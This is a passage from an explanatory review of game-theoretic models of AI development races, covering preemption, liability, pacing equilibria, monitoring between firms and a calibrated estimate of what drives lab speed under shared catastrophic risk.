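If one player waits in the nuclear case, the other waits too, but in the AI case the rival deploys immediately, at the same risk. D cancels because of this assumption about the rival, which the model doesn't derive. In Tan's model the value of AGI moves randomly over time, but his thresholds come from a single comparison of payoffs at the end of the race. He leaves it to future research to work out the value of being able to wait.

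Suppose instead that there is a probability r that the rival will hold back if the player does, in which case both get 0. In a winner-takes-all race, waiting then gives −(1 − r)(1 − π)D, and deploying is better only if V is above

(I + r(1 − π)D)/π.

At r = 0 this is the preemption threshold, and at r = 1 it is the survival threshold. The table uses the same values as before.

| Probability that the rival holds back (r) | Deploys above, D = 100 | Deploys above, D = 1,000 |
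|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 100% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The game is again a stag hunt. The larger the disaster, the less trust players need to avoid racing, though they still need some. If V is 20 and D is 100, a player should hold back if it is at least 30 percent sure that its rival will. If D is 1,000, 3 percent is enough.

D also affects the choice if the rival is certain to deploy, but only later. With λ = 0.2 a year, eight years of safety research bring π to 0.8, and another three and a half years bring it to 0.9. Suppose V stays at 20 and D is 100. A player that deploys now, at π = 0.8, expects −14. If it lets the rival win three and a half years later, it gets no prize but expects only −10, because the chance of disaster has halved. At D = 1,000 the figures are −194 and −100, so a player that believed a disaster would be this bad would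 rather let the rival win later than deploy now.

However, such a delay may be hard to sustain. Suppose both players plan to deploy when π reaches 0.9, and each has an even chance of being first. With D at 100, each expects −6. A player that deploys a moment earlier is certain to win and expects −2, with almost no extra danger. The rival can reason the same way and deploy earlier still. If an instant's lead is enough to win, they keep undercutting each other until π falls to 0.5, where winning is no better than losing. D does not affect this, because each step adds almost nothing to the risk. This is the best case for Tan's conclusion, and it resembles the 2013 model, in which tiny cuts in safety decide the race.

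If a player needs a longer head start to be sure of winning, the size of the disaster matters again. In this example, a player with D at 100 would deploy up to 17 months early to move first, while a player with D at 1,000 would deploy only up to about ten weeks early. These figures depend on the assumed rate of learning, so they aren't forecasts. The size of the disaster cancels out only if rivals can overtake each other by going slightly earlier and have no way of noticing and responding.

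Tan's result appears to conflict with a RAND study by Abraham and colleagues, which found that a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable. Tan replies that the study describes countries before a race begins, when each can still choose whether to accelerate, while in his model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. In both models, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to, so they differ mainly in what a country should expect. Tan also treats a rival that is developing AI as fast as it can as if it were about to deploy a system it considers 20 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, but it may not be.

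Tan's discussion of inspections supports this reading. If monitoring confirms that a rival can't deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to stop racing and wait until deployment is worth its risk. The leader's fear of disaster then affects its decision again, although the disaster would still harm both players equally. He also expects inspections to become destabilising near the end of the race, when a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first.

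### Believing oneself the safer player

So far both players have had the same chance of deploying safely. If a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the expected losses no longer cancel. In a winner-takes-all race, leading is better than following by

πV − I + D(π − π′),

where π is the player's own probability of success and π′ is the one it assigns to its rival. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the harm that the player thinks it prevents by getting there first. Leaders of AI companies have described this motive themselves.

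The premium lowers the deployment threshold to (I − D(π − π′))/π. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent.

| D | Deploys above, if both are equally safe | Deploys above, if the rival is less safe | Deployment is worth its risk above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | −50 | 262.5 |

At D = 1,000, the player would deploy even if a safe AI were worth nothing to it, because it would expect to lose 210 by deploying and 250 if its rival deployed instead. The worse this player thinks the catastrophe would be, the stronger its incentive to race.

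Tan concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe may have the strongest motive to race. He also argues that a "warning shot", a disaster serious enough to frighten everyone but not to end civilisation, would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability, although many people expect such an event to bring rivals together. The event would raise players' estimates of D, which has no effect on equally safe rivals and speeds up a player that considers itself safer.

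This leaves out part of what people might learn from an accident. If the accident also lowered π from 0.8 to 0.5 for both players, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. If players learned that their own precautions were no better than their rival's, the saviour premium would disappear.

The trap also depends on the players disagreeing about who is safer. Suppose both accept that one has an 80 percent chance of success and the other 75 percent, with D at 1,000. For the less safe player, the last term is negative because deploying would replace a safer AI with a more dangerous one. By the same formula, that player deploys only if V is above 80. The safer player knows this, so it has no need to rush while V is lower. If each player thinks it is the safer one, both have a threshold of −50 and neither can safely wait. Sharing evidence about safety practices could therefore slow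 a race even if it revealed a real difference between the players.

### Making the first to deploy pay more or gain less

Tan compares the race with the choice of a planner who cares about both players equally. The planner counts the disaster loss D twice, once for each player, and deploys only if V is above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With the usual values, this threshold is 62.5 at D = 100 and 512.5 at D = 1,000. A player that deployed only when the risk was worth it to itself would still deploy too early for the pair.

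One remedy is to make the leader liable for a disaster. If only the leader pays an extra amount when its AI proves unsafe, that amount doesn't cancel out, and the preemption threshold rises. Tan shows that in a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2D raises this threshold exactly to the planner's. At D = 100, a liability of 200 raises it from 12.5 to 62.5, while a liability of 100 would raise it to 37.5, the original survival threshold.

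A fine has no effect if nobody is left to collect it, so Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose it, whether or not a disaster followed. His formula doesn't quite match this proposal, because in it the developer pays the penalty only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If the loss is certain, a much smaller deposit works. At D = 100 and π = 0.8, a certain loss of 40 has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200.

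The smaller sum is still proportional to D, so it could be far too large for any company or country if D stands for the end of civilisation. Tan concedes that collateral of 2D is impossible in that case. He thinks partial liability would still help and would work best for severe but survivable accidents. He also concedes that a developer might gladly forfeit its deposit if the alternative were total defeat.

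The other remedy is a larger share for the follower. Tan finds that the race reaches the planner's threshold when the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

At D = 100, all three thresholds meet at 62.5 if the follower receives 40 percent of the prize. The players then deploy exactly when doing so is worth the risk for the leader alone and for both players combined. At D = 1,000, the required share is about 49 percent. At 50 percent nobody wants to go first, since the leader pays the cost of deployment and wins nothing extra. A share of 20 percent raises the preemption threshold only from 12.5 to about 21. As with the windfall clause, rivals have to give up most of the advantage of winning before the race becomes much safer.

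Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, corrected one step in this analysis. Tan's stated condition for the suicide region to exist contains V, although neither threshold depends on V. Kapelko shows that the region exists whenever (1 − π)D is larger than IS/(1 − 2S). In a winner-takes-all race (S = 0), any danger at all is enough. If the follower gets 10 percent and I is 10, the region closes when π reaches 98.75 percent at D = 100 and 99.875 percent at D = 1,000. With λ = 0.2, reaching those levels takes about 22 and 33 years of safety research, so a disaster ten times as bad requires only about 50 percent more time.

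Kapelko also objects that liability and prize-sharing both need an authority with power over the racers, which doesn't exist between states. He proposes instead a voluntary matchmaker that helps AI developers share computing power and data, charges them a fee for each deal, and spends the money on alignment research. This research speeds up safety learning until the suicide region closes. The fee has to cover the harm the deal itself does by bringing deployment closer.

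That requirement makes the scheme less attractive as the danger grows, because the fee rises with D while the benefit of a deal does not. With λ = 0.2, π = 0.8 and AI whose value grows 20 percent a year, two equal companies would sign up only if V were above 20 for each at D = 100, and above 200 at D = 1,000. Kapelko proves that the scheme fails if the research it funds also increases AI capabilities enough, and that arranging more deals doesn't help.

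### When the careless developer loses its own gains

An older family of models assumes the opposite, that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. In their simulations, 100 developers meet in pairs and race through W rounds of development. A safe developer bears a cost c in every round. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, finishing in W/s rounds. In each round, the two divide a market benefit b according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B. With probability p, a developer that was always unsafe suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

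If the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Payoffs are averaged per round, so a developer that finishes faster gets a higher payoff from the same prize. The payoffs in the table are scaled so that two safe rivals get 1 each.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2(1 − p)s | (1 − p)s |

When p is above 1 − 1/s, developers do better if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe. But safe conduct spreads through the population only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide the values of p into three regions.

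| Probability of disaster (p) | What spreads | What is best for developers as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Han and colleagues call these the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, and recommend regulation only in the dilemma zone. At p = 60 percent, for example, a developer facing a safe rival gets 1.2 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe. Two unsafe rivals get 0.6 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 67 percent it becomes a stag hunt, but unsafe development keeps spreading up to 78 percent because it is still risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a player with no idea what its rival will do.

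The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers. In a race between five, safe behavior spreads only when the probability of disaster is above about 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the others.

These developers are reckless partly because they lose so little in the model's disasters. At worst, an unsafe developer loses everything it has earned and ends up with nothing, which is barely worse than what a safe developer gets if it loses a short race. This corresponds to maximum enmity in the 2013 model. The innovation zone is also based only on the developers' payoffs. At a 20 percent risk with s = 1.5, they do best by racing, but a government weighing the harm to everyone else could easily disagree.

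In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and safe conduct spreads more easily. Han and colleagues assume that inspectors may catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round. With their main values (b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5) and no inspections, always-safe developers spread if the probability of disaster is above about 64 percent. If inspectors catch unsafe developers half the time, always-safe developers spread even with no risk of disaster.

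A frequent private penalty can thus replace the fear of disaster entirely, because the careful developer avoids the penalty and gains the customers its rival loses. The threat of retaliation also helps. Some developers in the model act safely in the first round and then copy what their rival did in the previous one. In a long race without inspections, this strategy spreads as long as the risk is above 25 percent.

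Han and colleagues also tested what happens if a disaster takes away the safe rival's payoff. In a short race almost nothing changes, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival had almost nothing to lose. In a long race, unsafe behavior becomes more common. With the same values and no inspections, the disaster risk needed for always-safe behavior to spread rises from about 64 to 74 percent. The risk needed for copying a rival's behavior to spread rises from 25 to 50 percent.

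Like the cancellation effect, this happens because precautions are worth less to a developer that can still lose everything through its rival's mistake. The comparison is cleaner than one between Tan's model and this one, since only the distribution of the loss changes. Han and colleagues consider the result an improvement, because they want more risk-taking in a long race with a fairly low risk. For someone worried about catastrophe, it is a warning that developers take less care when the damage is shared.

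### Developers with unequal connections

In these simulations, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. In real industries, a few large companies compete in many markets, while many small ones compete in only a few. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed about 1,000 developers on networks, where each raced against its neighbours and copied the more successful ones.

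Unsafe conduct barely changed when developers were placed on a grid, each with the same number of neighbours. But on networks where a few developers had very many links, it fell over most of the range the researchers tested. In short races, the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. In long races, some unsafe conduct persisted at risk levels where safety would have been better for everyone.

The well-connected developers explain most of the effect. In short races they tend to be safer than the others, and their neighbours copy them because well-connected developers earn more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developers permanently safe, many others became safe too. In long races, doing this to the single best-connected developer, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even when the risk was low and developers would have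 earned more by taking chances.

This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies. But the benefit nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, so it depends on big companies earning more simply because they compete with more rivals. The suggestion also fits a broad industry better than the race for AGI, where the few leading companies all compete with each other. And the developers in both studies are imitators, so the results describe how habits spread and can't show what a developer would do if it understood the danger and worked out its best response.

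### How much of the loss is the deployer's own

Tan's payoffs can be used to answer that question for losses that are partly private. If the entire disaster fell on the player that deployed, the follower's payoff in a winner-takes-all race would be 0, and each player would deploy only above the survival threshold. A player that believed in a loss of 1,000 would wait until V reached 262.5, even if it was certain its rival was about to deploy. It would not need trust, a treaty or inspections to wait, because if its rival deployed first, the rival alone would bear any disaster.

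Most disasters would be partly shared. Suppose a fraction h of the loss falls only on the deployer, and the follower suffers the rest as well. A player that expects its rival to deploy immediately then does so itself only if V is above

(I + h(1 − π)D)/π.

This is the formula for a rival that may hold back, with h in place of r, so a disaster that spares the follower a tenth of the damage has the same effect as a 10 percent chance that the rival will wait. At D = 1,000, either one alone raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, and both together raise it to 60. The more a player fears the disaster, the more a small private share deters that player.

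An accident might do more damage in the country where it happened, or bankrupt the company responsible, or send its executives to prison. But courts and customers can punish a developer only if they can connect the harm to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A developer would therefore bear little of the harm from a slow loss of jobs or of trust in information, even though everyone survives.

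Extinction has an h of 0, since no player escapes any part of it. Private loss therefore can't deter a developer who believes that AI could kill everyone, and only the hope that rivals will also wait can. A developer that expects a large but survivable accident, for which it would take the blame, has a selfish reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. So if two developers think disaster is equally likely, the one that fears the worse disaster could be the one that races.

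## Can rivals who watch each other slow down without an agreement?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to race because each player assumes its rival is about to deploy. Real rivals can watch each other and respond, so one firm's restraint might change what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask when this is enough to make two purely selfish firms hold back without a treaty, a contract or a regulator. They released the paper in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier".

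### The model

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it stays constant during a pause, and the firm can resume at any time. Safety research, laws and institutions raise a safety threshold at a constant speed g, which is slower than racing and which the firms can't affect.

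Both firms face a risk of disaster once the more capable firm's AI passes the threshold, and this risk stays the same or rises as that AI advances further. The risk depends only on the leader's AI, so a follower doesn't add to it unless it takes the lead. In a disaster, each firm loses its future profits and nothing else.

Firm i's profit at any moment is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. A year of full-speed development therefore raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both develop faster, as long as nothing goes wrong. Both firms discount future profit at rate r.

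For example, suppose α is 10 percent a year, β is 5 percent and r is 15 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). These values have the same proportions as one of the paper's examples, converted to yearly rates. They aren't estimates for the AI industry.

### When pacing together beats racing together

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they both advance at speed g, so they stay at the threshold and face no danger. Their profits grow at g(α − β), or 2.5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, those profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.025), or 8 times their current yearly value.

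If they race, their profits grow at the full α − β, or 5 percent a year, but they move further above the threshold every year. Fudenberg and Koh condense the resulting danger into an effective hazard, h, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is. The two values are then:

Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + h)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means

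h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth both firms give up when they slow from full speed to g. In the example it is 0.5 × 5 percent, or 2.5 percent a year. If the effective hazard is 4.5 percent, racing is worth 6.9 times current yearly profit, compared with 8 times for pacing.

Two firms that could decide together would pace whenever h is above this point. But each firm decides alone and may expect its rival to keep racing regardless. A firm loses more if it slows while its rival races, so h must be above a second, higher cutoff before the firm will pace alone.

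### Three levels of danger

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race slightly past the threshold, but then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, they race below the threshold, keep pace with safety research at the threshold, pause slightly above it and race far above it.

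Under either strategy, a firm's choice depends only on where the two firms and the threshold are now. A pair of such strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own strategy at any position, including positions they would never reach in practice.

The table shows what happens in the example if the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. All values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

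| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | A distant leader slows, rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 4% | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 8.0 | 6.3 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

At an annual hazard of 2 percent, a firm does better by racing than by pacing, even if its rival would cooperate. A firm at the threshold can also guarantee itself the value of racing, because its rival can at most keep up with it, so permanent pacing can't last. This is a deadlock, so an agreement would offer the firms nothing. Everyone else may still prefer pacing, since the hazard adds up to an 18 percent chance of disaster over ten years.

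At 4 percent the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both would rather pace, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. Suppose the hazard is 4.5 percent and one firm is at the threshold, two years of full-speed development ahead of the other. If it slows to the pace of safety research, its rival catches up in four years. If the rival then paces too, slowing is worth 7.4 to the leader, compared with 6.9 for racing. If the rival keeps racing, slowing is worth only 6.8, because the leader has given up its lead in exchange for four safe years. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

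So in this range a firm can't bring about restraint just by slowing down. But in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, according to UChicago News, competitors should respond to a convincing commitment to slower development by slowing down as well, which can leave every firm better off.

The racing equilibrium disappears when h exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 5 percent in the example. A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival slowed too, the leader would recover (1 − g)β of that, because the rival's product would improve less quickly. This is why the second cutoff contains α and the first contains α − β. But the leader's speed still determines the danger, so slowing makes the leader safe for as long as it stays ahead. Once the hazard exceeds the lost growth, the leader slows out of self-interest even if its rival is certain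 to keep racing, without needing to trust anyone or care about the public.

The label "pacing only" slightly overstates the result. The theorem shows that the pacing strategy remains an equilibrium and the racing strategy does not, but it does not rule out every other pattern of behaviour. Firms that follow the pacing strategy may also not end up safe, depending on where they start. With a constant hazard of 4.5 percent, two firms with equally advanced AI race forever if that AI is more than about 15 months of full-speed development above the threshold. They would rather have the growth than wait about two and a half years, with the hazard continuing, for safety research to catch up. Even at a hazard of 10 percent, which is well into the top region, the limit is only about 2.8 years of full-speed development.

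### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms favour pacing. One might expect racing to disappear when safety research is nearly as fast as racing, since pacing is then only slightly slower.

That is true if the whole danger appears as soon as AI passes the threshold. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the racing equilibrium in the example disappears when safety research reaches 90 percent of full speed. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.8 percentage points for every year of full-speed development above the threshold, both equilibria exist when safety research moves at half speed and still exist at 99 percent. At 99 percent the firms gain very little by racing, but they also pull ahead of safety very slowly, so the danger shrinks along with the gain. As safety research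 approaches full speed, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by less than 1 percentage point for each such year.

For gradual dangers, then, better safety research makes the race less deadly but may not change the firms' minds about running it.

### Firms that remember the past

Firms can also base their choices on what has happened before, for example by punishing a rival that sped up. To cover these strategies, Fudenberg and Koh use subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's plan is its best choice after every possible history. This means no firm relies on a threat it would not want to carry out.

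Memory doesn't help two firms that start level at the threshold if h is below the first cutoff and they discount the future heavily enough. Permanent racing is then the only subgame-perfect outcome. The discounting is heavy enough when r + h exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 25 percent in the example. With a discount rate of 15 percent, this result does not apply, so it does not rule out more complicated forms of cooperation.

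When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain permanent pacing with a grim trigger, as in the repeated RAND game. The trigger works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every later point on the path. The threat to race is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium at these hazards.

More cooperation isn't always safer, because firms may cooperate to increase their profits. If the firms are very patient, so that r plus the hazard is below α, both can earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races past the safety threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. In doing so, they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

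Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. It holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if r is above α, g is above one half and the firms start level at the threshold. The limit depends on how much profit a firm can guarantee itself by pausing. When a firm pauses, its rival becomes the leader and has a reason to be careful, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too. The paused firm benefits from that care. Each firm also knows it will have the same guarantee at later dates, which raises the profit it can guarantee itself by pausing earlier. No equilibrium can give a firm less than this guaranteed profit, so no equilibrium can be so dangerous that average profits fall below it.

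The limit is informative only if pausing guarantees a firm more than racing does. It is not informative at the values the paper uses for its main diagram, where safety research moves at 90 percent of full speed. When those values are converted to yearly rates as before, two firms that raced forever would have a 21 percent chance of disaster within 20 years, and the upper limit is no lower than that. The argument shows how a selfish rival can protect a firm that pauses, but it guarantees little protection unless the danger is much greater than these values imply.

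### Hidden capabilities

Up to this point, each firm could see exactly how capable its rival was. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until it is deployed, the model is hidden from the rival, earns no profit and creates no danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up can then race for a period L before its rival notices. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. When the hazard stays below (1 − g)α, the firms can pace only if L is short enough. The next table gives the longest L at which they can pace in the example, again with a constant hazard above the threshold.

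| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which the firms can pace |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | They can't pace at any lag |
| 2.75% | 10 months |
| 3% | 21 months |
| 4% | 7 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

Some of these lags are comfortably longer than the few months for which a company might keep a model to itself. But the example describes a slow industry, in which a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by about 10 percent. If the rates of profit growth, discounting and hazard were all five times as high, the tolerable lag would fall from 21 months at a 3 percent hazard to about four months at the equivalent 15 percent hazard.

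A firm might therefore gain by letting others see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that tracks a company's internal research. Learning that they are level can make two firms more reckless in a one-shot race, but here it helps them go slower, because each can respond to the other's acceleration before it has gone very far.

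Above the second cutoff, neither firm would want to pass the threshold even if nobody could see it do so. But racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, because if one of two evenly matched firms is sure to race forever, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms, each of which develops at full speed until it decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, as if either firm might cross an unknown line, so it ends when both have stopped. The firms keep the profits from whatever they have built.

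If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will develop past the point where, with its rival standing still, the added hazard from going a little further would exceed the proportional gain in profit. A firm can stop there without a promise from its rival because it knows the rival will notice and, finding itself developing alone, will see that it is better off stopping too.

The limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, two firms split a market according to how good their technologies are, and the hazard grows exponentially. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of time, having run about a 44 percent risk of disaster. Competition keeps two perfectly informed and rational rivals going until 3.5, which raises their risk to about 78 percent.

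If news of a stop arrives late, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival races on and the hazard continues. When the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though there are still others in which the firms stop. In the paper's main example, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent. The hazard is 100 percent a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within twelve months. With these numbers, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. The limit is this long because racing is so dangerous. With a hazard of 55 percent a year, it is six years.

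When the firms detect each other's actions faster than that, both eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. Each would like the other to stop first, though, so they may both wait and continue past the point where they should stop. The expected delay is short if detection is fast, because a firm gains very little by continuing after its rival stops when the rival will soon find out.

### Doubting that the rival is rational

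A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. *Racing to Ruin* gives each firm some probability of being such a "crazy" type. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, the outcome depends on trust as follows.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
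| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Racing forever becomes unlikely as trust grows |

At 50 percent trust, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds are so low because a firm that stops risks about half a year's profit for a chance to gain almost nine years' worth, which is a good bet even if the chance is modest. If both firms stop at once, each gets 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, each gets about 1.2 times, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets about 0.7 times. Firms would need more trust to stop if the race were less deadly.

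Better monitoring can backfire. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news of the other's actions takes an average of three years to arrive, the two can coordinate on stopping immediately. If it takes one year, neither stops, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, restraint becomes possible again, because a firm can gain by stopping first, knowing that a rational rival will quickly follow. A modest improvement in inspections could therefore do harm even where a large one would help. With higher trust, such as 50 percent, this problem doesn't arise at any of these speeds.

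### Does the size of the catastrophe matter after all?

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would find it easier to pace if they also counted some of the harm to society. In the earlier example, with a hazard of 2 percent, racing together is worth 8.3 and pacing together 8.0, so the firms race. If each firm also counted social harm from a disaster equal to three times its current yearly profit, racing would be worth slightly less than 8.0 and both would prefer to pace.

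In Tan's model a larger loss has no such effect, and three assumptions account for the difference.

Each of Tan's players expects that if they don't deploy, their rival will do so at once, at the same risk. The equivalent in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a firm that is level with a rival certain to race forever. If this firm slows down, it loses profit but faces the same hazard as before, because the rival now sets it. The firm therefore races however terrible the disaster would be. In both models, the size of the disaster cancels out of the decision when the rival doesn't respond. It matters again if a rival left in front might slow down too, as it would want to above the second cutoff.

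Deployment in Tan's model is also final, because the race ends with it. Trying restraint is less risky for a firm that can pause and restart, because it falls behind only until it notices that its rival has continued. Restraint doesn't require reversible pauses, since the firms in *Racing to Ruin* hold back even though their pauses are permanent. Reversibility may not always help, either. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could support an earlier stop, but could also keep a race going past the limit that applies when stops are permanent.

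The most important factor is whether a pause makes anyone safer. In one of these models safety research catches up during a pause, and in the other the danger ends when development does. *Racing to Ruin* also considers a technology that leaves a permanent background hazard after everyone has stopped. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain in profit from going further is no more than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard and λ′ is how fast it rises with further development. Suppose r is 10 percent and each year of development adds one percentage point to the hazard. If the hazard is 2 percent, the firm stops when another year would raise its profit by less than 8.3 percent. If the hazard is 12 percent, the firm continues until the gain is below 4.5 percent. A firm that already expects to lose everything has less to protect, so greater danger makes firms less careful and the race longer,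 which is worse than cancellation.

Whether fear of catastrophe restrains an AI company thus depends partly on where the danger comes from. A pause removes the danger from training and testing ever more powerful systems, but it leaves most of the danger from systems already in use, or from stolen copies of them, unless safety research can deal with those systems too.

### Two firms and a danger they both understand

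The upper limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* also holds with more than two firms if each sees the others stop, though each additional rival is another firm that might never stop. The results about pacing, hidden models and trust cover only two firms.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can only wait for safety to improve. Real AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, using computing power and staff that could otherwise build better models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competition leads firms to shift such resources from safety to speed. If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could do the same, a race would push capabilities past the safety threshold and also slow the threshold's rise. A pause could slow it too. If researchers needed more advanced models to learn how to control them, the threshold's growth rate, g, would fall when development stopped, and a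 pause might never end the danger. But a company that moved its idle engineers to safety work during a pause would shorten the wait.

Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is and how quickly the hazard rises beyond it. If one of two level firms underestimated the hazard and raced, the other might as well race too, just as one player's low estimate of the risk was enough to make both build in the two-player game. Even if good monitoring let each firm see exactly how fast the other was going, they could still disagree about how dangerous that speed was.

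## A calibrated estimate of what drives the speed of racing labs

Most of these models use numbers only to illustrate a mechanism. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan calibrates a model to one group's scenario for AI development, then estimates how much of the labs' speed comes from the prize and how much from the danger they impose on each other.

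### The race and its inputs

In the model, three labs each divide their computing power, or compute, between capability research, safety research and serving customers. They race through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can fully automate coding and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Each lab chooses a fixed share of compute for capability research, and its safety share stays at 5 percent. Compute doubles every six months, so even a lab with a tiny capability share eventually reaches the end of the period.

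If there is no catastrophe, each of the three labs keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out all three labs. Arriving early helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main case, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

Going slower makes the labs safer because each month of safety research removes about 8 percent of the remaining hazard. But it also adds risk because the labs spend longer exposed to the dangerous systems they already have.

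The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes three companies, a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half, and a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation based on safety assessments would cut that chance to about 40 percent. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In Gan's model, 40 percent is instead the risk that remains if the labs halt capability research for twelve months at the start and continue their safety work.

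### What a month of delay is worth

Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, which takes them through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three labs took one month longer, their chance of getting through safely would rise from 25 percent to about 27 percent, a relative increase of about 8.3 percent. He calls this increase the value of a month, which is the benefit of another month's safety research minus the harm of another month's exposure to risk.

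A rule that binds all three labs should keep slowing them down as long as another month of delay is worth more than it costs. One of the labs wins the prize whatever their common speed, so delay costs them as a group only by postponing their profits. Gan discounts future profits at 0.25 percent a month, so another month of delay is justified if it is worth more than 0.25 percent of those profits.

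A lab deciding alone faces a much higher hurdle. Its own research causes only a third of the danger, so by waiting a month it gets only a third of the benefit. It pays the full 0.25 percent for the delay, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls. It therefore waits only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, which means the full value must be at least 8.25 percent. That hurdle has three parts:

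- 0.25 percent is discounting, which would apply under a common rule too.
- 0.5 percent is the hazard externality, from the two thirds of the benefit that would go to the lab's rivals.
- 7.5 percent is the contest for the prize.

The next table shows the effect of removing one or both of the last two parts. The 37-month figure is calculated from the model's other results.

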